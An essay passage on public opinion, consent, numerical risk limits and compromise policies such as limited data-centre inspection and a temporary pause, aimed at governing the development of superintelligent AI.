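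When people rate the two goals separately, more of them prioritise human control of AI than competition with China. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten American adults think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China. In the same poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow.

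None of this shows that Americans would accept Chinese rule in return for safer AI. Falling behind in a technology is much less serious than living under a foreign dictatorship, and in a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 36 per cent of American adults said China was more advanced in developing AI. A voter who sets t at 0 might accept second place but choose speed if losing the race meant permanent Chinese control.

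Two polls compare concern about AI by age, but neither tests Bostrom's claim that old people have more reason to hurry than young people, because neither asked when people wanted superintelligence to arrive. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters who volunteered through online panels, 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. Bostrom's argument would suggest the opposite. The AP-NORC poll, however, found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60.

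Many of these opinions are probably weakly held. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 Americans about pausing some AI research, after telling them that some technology leaders disagreed with the idea. It found 51 per cent support, compared with 58 to 61 per cent in YouGov polls with other wordings, and warned that people might be giving opinions they had not really formed. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people in five countries ranked AI below problems such as war and unemployment. They also tested messages on 1,063 people, and the messages about extinction mobilised people least.

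A more useful survey would copy the Ukrainian experiment using AI policies that carry different chances of extinction and of lasting rule by a rival. Some people would probably reject any policy that involved one of the two dangers, and a vote or an average doesn't represent their views well.

### Who has the right to decide?

Häggström believes that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of the people it might kill. He recognises that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". That would be much harder to get than the support of American voters, since the United States has only about 4 per cent of the world's people.

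Imagine a group of 100 people choosing between fast development and strict control. Thirty of them hold human survival as a protected value and refuse to take any avoidable risk with it. Twenty refuse to give any authority the power to monitor everyone's computers. The other 50 are willing to weigh the risks.

If everyone has to consent, the first 30 block fast development and the other 20 block strict control. The result then depends on what happens without unanimous consent. If companies may continue until everyone consents to stopping them, the people who fear extinction lose. If companies have to stop until everyone consents to their work, the people who fear extinction get their way, but somebody has to enforce the ban, and the 20 have not consented to that. Requiring consent therefore does not avoid the disagreement, because people first have to agree on which side needs permission.

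Giving a veto to everyone at risk has the same difficulty. Everyone could veto fast development, since extinction would kill everyone. But seriously ill people who might die during a pause could claim a veto over the pause, and people who might end up under a tyranny could claim a veto over its enforcement. Agreement would be easier if groups of countries held the vetoes instead of individuals, as with the mixed committee that Russell proposed for the Cold War. But individuals would then depend on their governments, some of which might welcome stronger surveillance.

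Majority voting at least produces an answer. If half of the 50 who weigh risks join the 30 who put survival first, control wins by 55 to 45. The 20 who refuse surveillance may see this as a violation of their rights rather than an ordinary defeat, and offering them money could make them angrier, as it did the absolutists among the Israeli settlers and Palestinians. Constitutional rights can help by ruling out some actions even if a majority supports them. For example, a constitution could let voters regulate AI companies but forbid mass searches of private computers. Future generations would still have no vote, and a majority of living people might accept a risk mainly for their own benefit.

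Experts know more than most voters, but they disagree enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that range from under 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Experts do not all define catastrophe the same way, which explains some of the gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

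Even if experts agreed on the probability of each outcome, they could not work out from computer science how bad tyranny is. In the opening example, a panel of engineers who all set t at 0.5 would recommend control, a panel who all set it at 0 would recommend speed, and both could describe their advice as technical. People with protected values might object to either panel for making the trade at all.

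Without an agreed procedure, whoever is building the technology may end up making the decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that a few people with an exceptionally high tolerance for risk might deploy it. In the table of Jones's results, a person with γ at 1.01 would accept a 35 per cent risk of extinction for faster growth, about seven times as much as someone with γ at 2. Competition could make this worse, since a single developer with unusual preferences could go ahead.

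The most defensible arrangement is probably for experts to estimate the probabilities and publish their disagreements, for elected governments to decide how much risk to accept, and for constitutional rights to limit how governments enforce that decision. This would not satisfy people who reject any risk of extinction or people who reject any new inspection powers, but no procedure could satisfy both groups. It would at least stop companies from deciding for everyone and governments from presenting a choice about values as a scientific finding.

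### Limits on risk as numbers

A government could take a numerical risk limit from the models above, but it would also be adopting the values behind that limit.

| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | What people get in return | Whose interests count |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (Jones, γ at 2) | Economic growth of 10% a year | Living and future people, with the future discounted |
| 29% (Jones, γ at 2) | The same growth and lives twice as long | Living and future people, with the future discounted |
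| A few per cent (Binder) | Protection from other threats to humanity | Humanity as a whole |
| 97% (Bostrom's simplest model) | About 1,400 more years of life | People alive now |

These figures come from simplified models, and none of the researchers proposed them as laws. The differences between them mostly reflect what the researchers assumed about the benefits of success and which people count, and have little to do with how dangerous AI is.

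Public demands for safety often don't specify how much risk is acceptable. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. A regulator would still have to decide whether a 99 per cent chance of keeping control was enough. Häggström might reject those odds, but far worse odds would be acceptable under Bostrom's simplest model.

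Whoever sets a limit would also have to decide what it covers. If each new system could carry a 1 per cent risk of extinction, ten such systems would together carry a risk of about 9.6 per cent. Under an annual limit, small risks would likewise build up over the years. A limit on the total risk from all companies would be safer, but each company's allowance would depend on what its competitors were doing.

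Checking whether a system met the limit would be harder still. In one of his models, Bostrom assumed that safety tests could identify terrible systems but usually couldn't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. If real tests are no better, a company could not prove that its system met a 1 per cent limit. A government might then have to ban the system or rely on the judgement of people who disagree about the risk.

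These models also leave out the danger that enforcing a limit could lead to tyranny. A government could set separate limits on the chances of extinction and of lasting tyranny. If each limit were 1 per cent, the expected loss would be at most 0.015 for someone with t at 0.5, 0.02 at t = 0 and 0.03 at t = −1. These people could accept both limits without agreeing on how bad tyranny is, although they might disagree about which one to tighten.

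### Measures that both sides could support

The opening example offered only two policies. Suppose that inspecting the largest data centres, with strict limits on the inspectors' powers, would leave a 4 per cent chance of extinction and a 5 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. The expected loss is then 0.04 + 0.05 × (1 − t):

| Value of tyranny | Fast development | Strict control | Limited inspection |
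|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.065 |
| t = 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Both people now prefer limited inspection, although they still disagree about tyranny. With these invented figures, limited inspection is the best of the three policies for anyone who sets t between −0.2 and 0.6. Someone who sets t at 0.8 would still choose strict control, and someone who sets it at −1 would choose speed.

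American voters seem open to this kind of compromise. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78 per cent chose standards and 8 per cent no regulation. Standards also beat a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66 to 21 per cent. But when the only options were a ban and no regulation, the ban won by 63 to 17 per cent. Many people therefore chose the ban because they had no option between the two extremes. But it is easy to support standards in general, and some of that support might disappear once people learned what the inspectors were allowed to do.

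How a pause comes about also affects the risk of tyranny. Bostrom warns that a strong system for enforcing a pause could make the world more totalitarian. He worries least about a pause in which a leading company uses its head start to do extra safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could move the work into the military and make a coup easier. A tightly enforced worldwide ban might avoid some of these dangers, but it could last indefinitely or develop into a global tyranny. He also suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

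A brief, late pause of this kind should appeal to people with different priorities. It fits Bostrom's advice for people alive now, and people who give weight to future generations would welcome the lower risk of extinction. People who fear tyranny would have less reason to object to it than to a permanent ban, provided that the inspectors stayed out of private homes and the agreement really ended.

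Some people with protected values might also support it. If Baron and Spranca are right that such values are rules about actions, a person may refuse to let the state read private messages but not object to an inspector counting chips in a warehouse. Negotiators could find out which actions people refuse to accept and look for ways to reduce the risk without them. Someone who refuses to take any avoidable risk of extinction would still reject the launch at the end of the pause, but could support the pause.

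The agreement might not last once the easy safety gains ran out. Suppose that after two years the risk of extinction was still 10 per cent, and research was reducing it by only 1 per cent of its value each year. Under Bostrom's basic timing model, launching immediately would then be best for people alive now. Those who put future generations first would want to extend the pause, perhaps for decades, and inspectors would have to enforce it throughout. People who feared tyranny would have to decide whether they trusted those inspectors enough to keep waiting.
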